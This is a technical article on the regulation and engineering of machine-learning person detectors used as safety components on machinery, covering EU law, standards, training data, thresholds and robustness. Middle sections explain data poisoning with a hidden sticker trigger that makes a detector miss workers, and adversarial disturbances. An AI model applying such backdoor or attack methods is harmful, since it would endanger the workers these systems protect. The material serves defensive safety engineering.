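The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets health and safety requirements for machinery. It replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. According to the European Parliament's summary, a third party must assess six categories of products. Two of these involve machine learning, namely safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in.

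Specialists disagree about whether this covers a frozen network. In *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) take it to mean only systems that keep learning after they reach the market. Intertek (2025), a testing company, includes pre-trained and frozen networks, arguing that their behaviour evolved during training and that the result shows in operation.

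The narrow reading fits the wording better, because "using machine learning approaches" would have been enough on its own if every trained network counted as self-evolving. However, the purpose of the special rule favours the broad reading. Few developers would put a component that is still learning into a safety function, and TR 5469 advises against it, so under the narrow reading the rule would not cover most of the networks that developers want to use.

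The European Commission's guide to the regulation could bring some clarity, although it will not be legally binding. According to *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an article by the compliance software supplier IBF Solutions, the Commission released four chapters in autumn 2026, but none deals with AI-supported safety functions. In October the editorial group had not yet agreed on its draft for that topic.

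For the camera at the danger zone, the dispute may matter less than it seems. Wolny and colleagues point out that protective devices for detecting people are listed separately, in Part B of the regulation's Annex I. Even under the narrow reading, such a device may need a third-party assessment if no harmonised standard covers it. A manufacturer who follows a harmonised standard gets a legal presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) set a deadline of 20 January 2026 for the first standards on self-evolving behaviour, and 2034 for follow-up work.

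### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU's AI Act has its own category of high-risk systems, which includes an AI system that is a safety component of a product, or is itself the product, if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Until 2026, machinery was in Section A of the Act's Annex I, so manufacturers would have had to meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly, as well as those of the Machinery Regulation.

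The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, moved machinery to Section B. The Act's rules for classifying high-risk systems still apply there, but most of its other requirements no longer apply directly. Instead, the Commission must adopt delegated acts, which are detailed rules made under powers given by the legislators, to add requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and monitoring after sale. They must apply by 2 August 2028, so the Machinery Regulation may apply without them for up to eighteen months.

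The Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component. Recital 7 seems to narrow it considerably. Under the recital, the provider determines the system's intended purpose, and systems meant solely for user assistance, automation or convenience do not fulfil a safety function. A manufacturer might conclude that calling a camera an assistance system is enough to keep it from counting as a safety component.

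The operative articles are stricter than the recital, which cannot override them. Under Article 3(14), a component qualifies as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. Article 6(1a) exempts systems used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance and similar functions, but under Article 6(1b) such a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety.

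The wheel loader's camera illustrates how Article 3(14) differs from GS-BAU-70. Formally, the camera contributes nothing to the required risk reduction, but its purpose is to keep the driver from running somebody over, which makes it a safety component under Article 3(14). Calling it a convenience in the manual would hardly change that, since a driver who relies on it could kill somebody when it fails. Whether it is also high-risk still depends on the third-party assessment.

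The articles do not settle whether a failure "endangers" people when another safeguard would catch it. For example, a wrong movement by the learned gripper control could hit somebody, but the light curtain would normally have stopped the gripper first. If such a failure does endanger people in the sense of the articles, much ordinary machine control based on AI would count as a safety component.

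Wolny and colleagues raised a more basic objection before the Omnibus, and it is still relevant. They argue that neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act explains why meeting its requirements would make a machine safe. A manufacturer that complies with both laws may therefore still have to show separately that the camera misses few enough people.

### Standards in preparation

TR 5469 is still the current edition, but ISO/IEC is preparing a successor, TS 22440, in three parts. Part 1 will turn guidance into requirements, which ISO/IEC intends developers to use with existing functional safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance with specific details on machine learning. The last part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, will contain worked examples. It was a committee draft when the comment period closed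 in April 2026.

The revision of IEC 61508 is further along. Voting on the third edition of Part 1, which covers general requirements, closed on 13 November 2026, according to the IEC project record. Part 3, on software, reached the final approval stage in June. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date, and the 2010 edition remains in use until then.

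According to the IEC list of changes, the new software part will have a separate annex with guidance on "data driven systems". The term does not necessarily refer to machine learning, because a conventional controller that reads its speed limits from a table is also data-driven, even though an engineer can check every entry.

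## Building the best achievable learned component

Developers can make a learned component err less often before anyone adds a monitor or a backup, whatever the component's role in the safety function. Most of this work is error avoidance, because it happens before the component goes into service. A component is the best achievable when no available measure would further reduce its dangerous errors at reasonable cost.

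### Best achievable, good enough and state of the art

A component is good enough if it meets a fixed target, such as less than one dangerous miss per million entries into the danger zone. It is state of the art if it does as well as the best existing comparable components.

Suppose the best detectors on the market miss one person in 10,000 entries. A developer trains a network on pictures from the customer's own factory and reduces this to one in 50,000, after which every further improvement would be too expensive. This network is the best achievable and beats the state of the art, but it still misses people 20 times as often as the target allows. Conversely, in a small, evenly lit cell where everybody wears the same orange suit, an ordinary network might meet the target even though the developer has left several cheap improvements undone and it is therefore not the best achievable.

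"Best achievable component" is not an established term, but the idea is familiar from British health and safety law, which requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a risk typically meets this standard if the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. However, ALARP applies to the risk of the whole system, so a machine can fall short of it even if its network is the best achievable. For example, a fence may reduce that risk more cheaply than another year of work on the network.

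### Narrowing the task

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) proposes that developers first check whether they need machine learning at all. Nobody can completely specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", but "detect obstacles within 10 metres" is precise enough for conventional sensors and software. It also covers pedestrians, since every pedestrian is an obstacle. If stopping for any object in the danger zone is acceptable, a light curtain is enough. A neural network is needed only if the machine must keep running while pallets pass through.

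The developers then define the operating domain, either as a range of possible inputs or as a profile of actual use. For the camera, this might include lighting brightness, camera height and types of work clothing. A narrow domain leaves fewer situations to cover, but someone has to be able to enforce its limits. For example, if the domain excludes white overalls, someone has to make sure that painters don't enter the area wearing them.

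Although nobody can define a person completely, some statements apply to every person. Salay and Czarnecki recommend writing down the strongest such partial specification. In their example, a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall, and anything standing upright with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, properly connected, is very likely a pedestrian. The first condition rules objects out and the second rules them in, but a wheelchair user meets only the first. Other statements describe changes that should not affect the output:

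F(g(I)) = F(I)

Here, I is a picture, F is the network and g is a change, such as moving the person a little to the right or dimming the light. Such a statement covers an unlimited number of pictures, which no training set can do. Developers can use it to check the data, choose a type of network and test the result. The conditions about body parts are harder to use, because "leg" is no easier to define in pixels than "person".

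### Deriving the data from the hazards

ISO/IEC links the data to the hazard analysis through four questions. Does every dangerous scenario in the analysis have matching data? Do the data cover all reasonable variations of that scenario? Are the data numerous and diverse enough? Do the results stay stable under changes a person would consider irrelevant?

Suppose the hazard analysis lists "person in the zone at restart", and the developers distinguish five kinds of clothing, four postures, five backgrounds and three lighting conditions, which makes 300 combinations. ISO/IEC suggests borrowing combinatorial methods from conventional software testing. A common one is to include every *pair* of values at least once, which takes at least 25 pictures, because there are 25 pairs of clothing and background. But such a set may show white overalls in front of a white cabinet, and white overalls on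 a crouching worker, without showing a worker in white overalls crouching in front of the cabinet. For a scenario that can be fatal, it is therefore safer to cover all 300 combinations, with many pictures of each.

If real pictures are lacking, developers can generate some by simulation, or remove common ones to restore the balance.

### People missing from the labels

Annotators overlook some of the people they should label. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2025) re-examined the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a widely used collection of street scenes, and found that at least 18% were missing or inaccurately placed. In a larger study, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2026), annotators relabeled four well-known collections, and experts then counted the visible objects that still had no label.

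| Collection | Unlabelled objects in the original | Unlabelled objects after relabelling | Missing labels for larger, clear objects, relative to all original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% | 2.4% |
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% | 2.4% |
| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% | 3.6% |

KITTI's first figure includes objects in regions that the original annotators deliberately left out. The last column counts only objects that are at least 40 pixels high and that the new annotators largely agreed on. It is probably the better guide for a camera a few metres above a danger zone, because people look large in its images. Even so, a few per cent is high compared with a target of one miss per million entries.

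If a crouching worker has no label in the training data, the network learns to treat that worker as background. Missing labels also affect testing, because a miss isn't counted when the person has no label. Suppose a test set shows 1,000 people, 20 of whom have no label because they are half hidden. The network misses all 20, as well as five of the other 980. The developers count only five misses and calculate a miss rate of about 0.5%, but the true rate is 2.5%.

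The detectors in the 2026 study show the same effect. Penquitt and colleagues took detectors that other developers had trained on the original labels and tested them against both the original and the corrected labels. They measured average precision, a score that reflects both misses and false detections. On COCO, one detector's average precision fell from 52.4 with the original labels to 47.2 with the corrected ones. On KITTI it fell from 78.5 to 27.3, partly because the new labels cover regions that the original annotators had left out. Scores on Cityscapes rose slightly.

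These tests measure how much bad labels distort a result. *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025) comes closer to measuring how much a network improves with good ones. Its experiments deliberately corrupted the training data with missing, false and noisy labels, and correcting the labels before training reduced the loss in average precision. This supports label checking, but the errors were artificial, and average precision does not separate dangerous misses from harmless mistakes. None of these experiments measures how much label checking would reduce misses at a danger zone.

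### What label checking costs

Penquitt and colleagues (2025) split the question "Is this a pedestrian?" into "Is this a real human?" and "What is the person doing?" At least eleven people answered each question. If ten of eleven see a human and nine of eleven say the person is standing or walking, the label becomes 10/11 × 9/11, or about 0.74, instead of a plain yes. At a danger zone, developers should drop the second question, because a person lying on the floor needs protection at least as much as one standing.

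The most careful method of drawing and validating the boxes took nearly four minutes of work per box, not counting the manual removal of duplicates. At that rate, 100,000 boxes would take more than 6,000 hours. The quickest method took 82 seconds per box, but Penquitt and colleagues warn that careless correction may introduce more errors than it removes.

Software can suggest which labels to check, typically by comparing them with a detector's output. The tools in the 2025 study missed up to 66% of the errors. In the 2026 study, three specialised tools did worse than a simple method that takes the detections with no matching label and sorts them by the detector's confidence. On COCO, this method found 51% of the errors, and 38% of the cases it flagged were real errors. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) trains a tool on simulated label errors and reports better results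 than earlier methods on both real and simulated errors.

Reviewing *every* detection without a matching label found at least 98% of the errors in all four collections, but on COCO only about one in 48 of these detections led to a real error. At 38 seconds per review, the time the simplest check took in the 2025 study, finding one error would take about half an hour. Penquitt and colleagues call this approach impractical, which is true for huge general collections, but it may be practical for a few thousand pictures of a single danger zone.

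### More pictures of rare dangers

If the training pictures reflect ordinary operation, the most dangerous situations hardly appear in them. ISO/IEC considers it appropriate to include rare events with serious consequences in proportion to their risk rather than their frequency.

Suppose one entry in 100,000 involves somebody lying in the path of the machine, and missing this person would do 1,000 times as much harm as missing somebody who is walking past and can still jump back. In 100,000 pictures chosen by frequency, there would be one of a person lying down. Chosen by risk, there would be about 990:

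100,000 × 1,000 / (1,000 + 99,999) ≈ 990

These should be 990 different pictures. With 990 copies of the same one, the network could simply learn that person's blue jacket.

*Learning to Annotate Delayed and False AEB Events* (2026) applies a related method to finding the rare recordings in which a car's automatic emergency braking (AEB) acted too late or without need. The developers generated additional realistic examples of these rare events and removed mislabelled examples of the common ones. When the system was set to find 90% of the rare events, about 60% of the recordings it flagged contained such events, the best result among the methods compared. The system is in production use, but it still misses one rare event in ten, and it sorts recordings instead of controlling the brakes. The experiment therefore suggests that enriching the data works, but it doesn't show how many misses this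 would prevent in a safety function.

### Corrupted and poisoned data

Hardware faults can corrupt pictures, labels and weights by accident, and an attacker can do so on purpose. In data poisoning, the attacker manipulates the training data so that the network behaves normally in tests and fails only under a condition the attacker has chosen. For example, an attacker might add pictures of workers with a small green sticker on their helmets and label these pictures "empty". If nobody in the test set wears the sticker, the network passes every test but misses anyone who wears one.

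ISO/IEC recommends recording, throughout the life of the model, where the data come from, who may change them and how good they are. The risk of poisoning is higher if developers rent computing power from another company for the training, and encrypting the data to protect trade secrets is not enough to prevent it. A checksum, a short number calculated from a file, can reveal whether somebody has altered the weights after release, but it cannot reveal poisoning because the weights were already poisoned when the developers released them.

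One defence is to run the finished network on clean pictures, remove the neurons (its small computing units) that hardly react, and test it again. This would remove a neuron that responds only to the green sticker. But it would also remove a neuron that responds only to welders' masks if the clean pictures show no welders, so the pictures have to include the rare dangerous situations.

### Choosing and simplifying the network

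ISO/IEC advises training models of several sizes and preferring the smaller ones if they meet the other objectives, because large models tend to be too sensitive to small changes in the input. If the partial specification requires that the output not depend on where in the picture the person stands, Salay and Czarnecki recommend a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the picture.

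Regularization discourages a network from fitting the peculiarities of its training pictures. In a common form, training minimises

error on the training pictures + λ × Σ w²

where w stands for each weight and λ sets how much large weights count against the network. A weight then stays large only if it reduces the error enough to justify its size. Smaller weights usually also mean that a faint smear on the lens changes the score less. Another form, called dropout, switches off random parts of the network during training, so that it can't rely on a single neuron for any feature. (Adversarial training, which uses deliberately disturbed pictures, is a matter of robustness.)

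Regularization does not make up for missing data. If everyone in the training pictures wears a yellow vest, the vest remains an excellent clue that a person is present, even when regularization keeps the model's weights small.

Developers often compress the network after training, partly to get faster answers. They can remove less important weights (pruning), store each weight with fewer digits (quantisation), or train a small network to imitate the outputs of a large one (distillation). ISO/IEC also mentions easier interpretation as a reason, but acknowledges that even a reduced network is too large for anyone to trace what each parameter contributes.

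Compressing a network can increase its errors in rare scenarios with little effect on its overall accuracy. Suppose a test set has 10,000 pictures, 50 of which show welders, and pruning raises the number of missed welders from 5 to 15. The overall accuracy drops by 0.1 percentage points, but the network now misses 30% of welders instead of 10%. Developers should therefore retest the compressed network separately on each dangerous scenario.

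### Looking for the reasons behind an output

A saliency map shows which parts of a picture most influenced the output. The simplest kind shows, for each pixel, how much the output score would change if that pixel's brightness changed slightly. If the map for a correctly detected worker highlights only the yellow vest, the developers know they need pictures of people without vests.

In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) tried this with a network that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. For one weld, the map highlighted the dark line where metal was missing. They also had a program change the picture step by step until the network classified the weld as sound, and the changes included the same dark regions. Both results suggest that the network had learned to recognise the defect itself, at least in this picture.

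Each saliency map is evidence about only one image, and ISO/IEC notes that such explanations are always incomplete. A hundred sensible maps of standing workers are no evidence about crouching workers. The maps are therefore better at revealing a weakness than at showing that there is none.

### Analysing the training process

A process failure modes and effects analysis (process FMEA) goes through the steps of a process and asks what could go wrong at each, what the effect would be and how to prevent or notice it. Manufacturers have long used it for production lines. ISO/IEC recommends it for training, to find sources of bias and other limitations before the component goes into service. For the camera, part of the analysis might look like this:

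| Step | Possible failure | Effect | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | nobody records the night shift | misses in artificial light | compare recording times with the shift plan |
| Labelling | annotators skip half-hidden people | misses that the tests don't reveal | several annotators per picture |
| Dividing the data | frames from one film end up in both training and test sets | test results look too good | assign whole films to one set |
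| Training | the developer loads an old version of the labels | corrected errors return | record the version with every training run |
| Compression | pruning removes rarely active neurons | more misses in rare situations | repeat the tests for each scenario |
| Installation | a technician copies the wrong weights file | an untested network runs in the machine | compare checksums at start-up |

Most of these failures are ordinary human mistakes, and preventing them costs much less than collecting more data. The analysis covers only the failures its participants think of, so it should include people who know the machine and the shift work as well as those who train the network.

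### Where to set the threshold

Once training is finished, the developers still have to choose the decision threshold. If p is the probability that a person is in the danger zone, C_miss the cost of a miss and C_stop the cost of a false stop, then letting the machine run has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and stopping it has one of (1 − p) × C_stop. Stopping is cheaper if

p > C_stop / (C_stop + C_miss)

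If missing a person is 999 times as bad as a false stop, the machine should stop whenever the probability that someone is there exceeds 1/(1 + 999), or 0.001. It should therefore stop even when it is 99.8% likely that nobody is there.

This calculation works only if the network's scores are calibrated, meaning that they match the actual frequencies. Suppose a network gives a score of 0.0005 to each picture in a set, and one in 100 of them shows a person. The machine keeps running, with an expected loss of 0.01 × 999, or about ten false stops, when stopping would have had an expected loss of about one.

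Over-representing people in the training data also distorts the scores. Suppose a person is in view for 3.6 seconds per hour, or in one frame in 1,000, but half of the training pictures show people. A picture that scores 0.5 then fits both groups equally well. In operation, however, empty frames outnumber the others by 999 to 1, so the true probability that the picture shows a person is 0.001. If the machine should stop at that probability, the right threshold for the uncorrected score is 0.5. If the developers instead set the score threshold to 0.001, the machine would stop at a true probability of about one in a million, so often that operators would probably soon disconnect the camera.

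Checking the calibration at such low scores takes many pictures. If a score of 0.001 is correct, a sample of 1,000 pictures with that score should contain one person on average, but more than a third of such samples would contain none. A sample of 10,000 should contain ten people, give or take about three.

Developers also cannot assume that a good detector's scores are meaningful. In the 2026 study, Penquitt and colleagues compared the probabilities from six detectors with the distribution of the annotators' answers. For correctly located objects on COCO, the detectors assigned between 25% and 75% of the probability differently from the annotators. This difference had almost no correlation with average precision. Agreement with annotators is not quite the same as calibration, but the result suggests that a detector can rank well in a benchmark and still produce scores unsuitable for this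 formula.

C_stop has to include the risk that operators bypass the camera. A miss in a single frame rarely matters, so the formula fits best at the last moment when the machine can still stop.

The same reasoning can help developers choose between whole systems. Di Francesco and colleagues compared three ways of inspecting welds: an inspector whom they assumed to be perfect, their network alone, and the network with the inspector checking any reported crack or missing metal. The combination was cheapest for sound welds, at about £44 per picture against £350 for the inspector, but the inspector was cheapest for cracked welds, because a missed crack can be very expensive. If the three kinds of defect are equally common, the combination is the best choice only when more than about 84.5% of the welds are sound. The best system therefore depends on where the customer uses it. The system with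 the lowest expected cost may still exceed a fixed limit on the miss rate.

### Is the best achievable enough?

A manufacturer who has done all this might argue as follows:

1. Nobody has to do more for safety than is reasonably practicable.
2. If a component is the best achievable, reducing its dangerous errors further would take more than is reasonably practicable.
3. This component is the best achievable.
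4. Therefore the manufacturer has done enough, and the machine may go into service.

Salay and Czarnecki point out that ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, requires software developers to work rigorously enough that the remaining risk should be acceptable, and does not focus on measuring a program's error rate. A manufacturer may ask why careful work should be enough for a hand-written program but not for a neural network.

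One answer is that many of the methods behind this rigour do not work for neural networks. Salay and Czarnecki calculated how many of the standard's methods remain usable, weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a complete specification, about half of the verification and testing methods are unusable, even if people can read the implementation. With a complete specification but an unreadable implementation, nearly all of the testing methods remain usable, but only about a quarter of the verification methods do. A typical person detector has neither a complete specification nor a readable implementation.

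The third premise is also hard to establish. KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, objects to defining safety by criteria for the process instead of the product. KAN argues in *Is product safety compatible with complex‚ artificial intelligence?* that somebody would first have to show that these criteria are complete and reliable. There is little evidence for the measures in this field. ISO/IEC recommends regularization, pruning and process FMEA without stating how much any of them reduces dangerous errors.

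The biggest gap in the argument is that the first premise only limits how much effort anyone can demand of the manufacturer, which does not show that the result is fit for use. Similarly, a builder who has done everything practicable to strengthen an old bridge may still have to keep it closed if it is still unsafe.

### When the best is still too dangerous

Suppose the best achievable detector misses one person in 10,000 entries. At one entry per hour, that is 10⁻⁴ misses per hour, a hundred times the upper limit for performance level d and too high even for level a. ISO/IEC states that the required level of functional safety does not depend on whether a system uses AI, and Beckers likewise applies the requirements of ISO 13849 and IEC 61508 to AI-based safety systems. The detector is therefore not acceptable as the only protection, even if no better one can be built.

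ALARP does not support the manufacturer's conclusion either. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how many industries combine it with a second, higher threshold, above which a risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that a system typically has to be shown to be both tolerable and ALARP. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, mentioned earlier, has separate arguments for ALARP and for a quantitative target. An outside assessor needs the second argument too, because, according to *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026), the assessor must be able to see easily that the risk is tolerable.

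The manufacturer could argue that the fixed limit is too strict because people may be worse off without the network. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists several accepted criteria that rely on comparisons. Developers can use them under ISO 21448, a standard for hazards in road vehicles that arise without a malfunction. One requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing one, and another requires its benefits to outweigh the risks it adds. This argument has some merit for the wheel loader, whose driver also overlooks people. It is weak for the danger zone if a light curtain could provide the required protection, because a manufacturer who has ignored that option hasn't done everything practicable.

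### When to stop improving

The definition of the best achievable component assumes that improvement eventually stops, but developers can always collect more pictures. Suppose a network trained on 10,000 pictures misses 100 people per million entries, each new picture costs €2, and each doubling of the data prevents a fifth of the remaining misses.

| Doubling | Cost | Misses prevented per million entries | Cost per prevented miss |
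|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 20,000 pictures | €20,000 | 20 | €1,000 |
| 20,000 to 40,000 pictures | €40,000 | 16 | €2,500 |
| 40,000 to 80,000 pictures | €80,000 | 12.8 | €6,250 |

The cost per prevented miss rises by the same factor with each doubling, and the table shows no natural stopping point. The developers have to decide when to stop, based on how much preventing a miss is worth and how many machines they sell. The last column assumes a million entries in total. With a hundred million, each doubling prevents a hundred times as many misses for the same money, so a large manufacturer may have reason to keep improving a network that a small one would consider finished.

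Di Francesco and colleagues show how to calculate when to stop testing. Further tests are worth paying for only if they could change the decision. The value of a test is therefore the expected cost of the best choice without the new information, minus the expected cost with it. For 100 pictures of welds with missing metal, even perfect knowledge of the network's reliability would be worth at most £5,107. For sound welds it would be worth almost nothing, because the choice of method would stay the same.

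This makes the decision transparent, but the result is only as reliable as the costs used to calculate it. The rule is also more lenient than the usual reading of ALARP. Di Francesco and colleagues stop when the cost exceeds the benefit, whereas ALARP's "grossly disproportionate" test requires the cost to exceed the benefit by a wide margin. The size of that margin is a matter of judgement, so ALARP gives a range in which stopping is defensible.

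Another approach is to stop when several measures in a row have brought no measurable improvement. This works for common errors. But if a network misses one person in 100,000, a test with 10,000 people will most likely show no misses, both before and after a measure that halves the rate. The developers may then conclude that they have built the best achievable component when their test is only too small to show further improvement.

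## Robustness to disturbed inputs and faulty hardware

A network that does well on test images can still fail when dirt collects on the camera lens or a bit flips in memory. Robustness is the ability to keep giving correct outputs when disturbances to the inputs or hardware stay within stated bounds. Training can make a network more robust, which is a form of error avoidance, and checks that catch flipped bits during operation are a form of error control.

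### Robustness, accuracy and safety

"Robust against dirt" means little until somebody states how much dirt, where on the lens and how dark. If D is the set of disturbances that the developers have listed, a network F is robust for a picture I when

F(d(I)) = the correct answer for I, for every disturbance d in D

At a danger zone, the useful definition of robustness is the stricter one, which requires the output to stay correct when the input is disturbed. Much of the research literature defines robustness only as the output staying the same, so a network that misses a welder in every version of a picture counts as robust.

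Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that meet this condition. Suppose 1,000 test pictures show people, and the detector recognises the people in 990 of them without any disturbance, so its ordinary accuracy is 99%. The developers then search for a harmful disturbance for each picture and find one for 50 of the 990. The robust accuracy is at most 94%, because the search may have missed harmful disturbances for other pictures. If a mathematical proof rules out any harmful disturbance for 850 pictures, the robust accuracy is at least 85%.

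Neither kind of accuracy is the same as safety. The test set may contain no welders, and missing a passer-by lowers the accuracy as much as missing a person lying in the machine's path. But a disturbance that hides somebody for only one or two frames may be harmless.

Beckers uses "robustness" more broadly, for the ability to handle cases that do not exactly match the training data. Pavlitska and colleagues treat unfamiliar situations as a separate problem of generalisation. The narrower use is more practical for developers because the two problems have different remedies. Developers need pictures of welders if the training data contain none, but they need smeared copies of existing pictures if the network fails to detect a welder behind a faint smear.

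### Four kinds of disturbance

| Disturbance | Example at the danger zone | How developers can state the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case small changes | a calculated pattern, too faint for people to notice | largest change per pixel, or total change |
| Natural disturbances | dirt, glare, fog, blur | type and strength, such as a spot covering up to 2% of the picture |
| Changed surroundings | a new hall with a different floor and lighting | a list of conditions in the operating domain |
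| Hardware faults | a flipped bit in a weight | number, location and duration of the faults |

*Robustness assessment of deep neural networks*, a handout from IFA, the research institute of the German Social Accident Insurance, places input disturbances on a spectrum. They range from microscopic changes, in which neighbouring pixels vary almost independently, to large changes that alter what the picture means.

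Training helps less as a disturbance hides more of the scene. If fog hides a worker completely, the picture is the same as one of an empty foggy zone, and no network can tell them apart. IFA concludes that only the design of the whole system can reduce this remaining uncertainty, for example through additional sensors. Another option is a monitor that recognises unfamiliar or unusable pictures during operation.

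### Why a tiny change can matter

A 640 × 480 colour picture consists of 921,600 values, three for each pixel. If they run from 0 to 1, one grey level is 1/255. Suppose a very simple network multiplies each value by a weight of +0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. An attacker who knows the weights raises every value with a positive weight by one grey level and lowers all the others by one. The score then rises by

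921,600 × 0.001 / 255 ≈ 3.6

If the attacker instead chose at random which values to raise, most of the effects would cancel out, and the score would typically shift by only about 0.004:

√921,600 × 0.001 / 255 ≈ 0.004

Many real networks behave roughly like a simple sum when their inputs change slightly. Pavlitska and colleagues therefore suspect that part of this weakness comes from the structure of networks, in which case better data would not eliminate it. The calculation shows that even a purely linear network can have the same weakness, although Nolte and colleagues attribute it to the strong nonlinearity of networks.

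An attacker can disturb a network's input without access to the computer. TR 5469 cites an experiment in which stickers on objects changed a network's output significantly. It also notes that a disturbance calculated for one network often works on others. This is a particular concern if a manufacturer starts from a publicly available network.

Whether a machine needs protection against such attacks depends on who could carry them out. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, it is sometimes appropriate to omit protection if attackers could harm only themselves. A worker who wears a vest with a printed pattern to avoid annoying stops may also endanger a colleague who borrows it. Since operators are known to bypass protective devices, the manufacturer should expect this kind of misuse.

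Worst-case tests are useful even when nobody is attacking the system. If no change of up to one grey level per pixel value can make the system miss a worker, sensor noise of that size can't either.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights w that minimise the average error on the training pictures. Adversarial training minimises the average of the *largest* error that a permitted disturbance δ can cause:

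minimise over w: average of [ maximum over δ of error(F_w(I + δ), y) ], where no value of δ is larger than ε in either direction

Here y is the correct answer for picture I, and ε is the stated bound, for example two grey levels. For a picture of a crouching worker, one round of training might go like this:

1. The program calculates, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the error, and shifts it slightly in that direction.
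2. It cuts back any change that exceeds ε.
3. It repeats both steps about ten times, until the worker's score has dropped from 0.6 to 0.3.
4. It adjusts the weights so that this disturbed picture gets a higher score.

Each of the ten search steps takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so training takes roughly eleven times as long.

The search in the first three steps may miss the worst disturbance, so a low error after training does not prove robustness. A thorough test needs a much more extensive search. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of test problems whose developers wanted to remove any picture for which a search could find a harmful disturbance. For each picture, they allowed 100 search steps from each of 1,000 starting points.

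Adversarial training usually makes a network somewhat less accurate on undisturbed inputs. The same set of problems contains two adversarially trained networks that classify pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. The network trained against disturbances of up to two grey levels classified 59.78% of undisturbed pictures correctly, and the one trained against disturbances of up to one grey level classified 62.21% correctly. Ordinary networks reach well over 90%. However, the developers had also made both networks unusually small so that verification tools could handle them, which probably explains much of the gap.

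IFA links the trade-off to a general limit of learning from data: a model that reacts less to chance details in its data also fits the real pattern less closely. For example, a detector that ignores faint changes may also miss a hand when only a few pixels of it are visible behind a pallet.

Some developers have tried to clean disturbed pictures before the network receives them. Two such filters, MagNet and Defense-GAN, failed in some scenarios, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text. Randomly resizing or compressing the picture does not reliably help either, because an attacker can calculate a disturbance that works on average across many random versions. Developers should therefore test a defence against an attacker who knows about it.

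### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, runs the network on all of them and takes the majority answer. Unlike adversarial training, it comes with a robustness guarantee.

Suppose the network answers "person" for at least a share p of all possible noisy copies. If somebody then changes the original picture by a total of r, this share cannot fall below

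Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed random number is less than z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. The total change r is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the values. The majority answer remains "person" as long as the share stays above one half, so the guarantee covers every change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

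With noise of 0.25 and a lower bound of 0.99 for p, this radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. If the input changed by 0.25, for example, at least 91% of the noisy copies would still be classified as "person".

A radius of 0.58 is very small for a camera image. Brightening the whole 640 × 480 picture by one grey level changes 921,600 values by 1/255 each, a total change of √921,600 / 255, or about 3.8, which the guarantee does not cover. It also does not cover a single pixel turning from black to white, which changes three values by 1 each, a total of √3, or about 1.7. It does cover brightening a patch of 85 × 85 pixels by one grey level.

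The network may well cope with a slightly brighter picture, but the guarantee is not evidence that it will. For the guarantee to cover the brightening with the same p, the noise would have to be about 1.6, which is more than the whole range from black to white and would hide the person.

Calculating the lower bound for p also takes many runs of the network. For 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99, the network has to classify 688 out of 688 noisy copies as "person", because 0.99⁶⁸⁸ is about 0.001. At 20 frames per second, that is nearly 14,000 runs per second. The developers could do the calculation in advance for their test pictures, but the guarantee would then apply only to inputs very close to those pictures. TR 5469 calls randomized smoothing efficient, which is fair in comparison with training several networks on noisy data, but it takes a lot of computation at run time.

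The guarantee also covers wrong answers. If the model labels most noisy copies of a picture of a welder as "nobody", the formula guarantees that small changes to the picture will not correct the error.

### Formal verification

Verification tools try to prove that no disturbance within the bounds can change the decision. A simple method calculates the range of possible values at each step of the network. For example, suppose a network receives two pixel values, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Two neurons calculate h = 2a − b and k = a + b. The score is 0.6 + h − k, and the machine stops if the score is at least 0.25.

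The smallest possible h is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the largest possible k is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. The score is therefore at least 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.2. This lower bound is below the threshold, so the proof fails.

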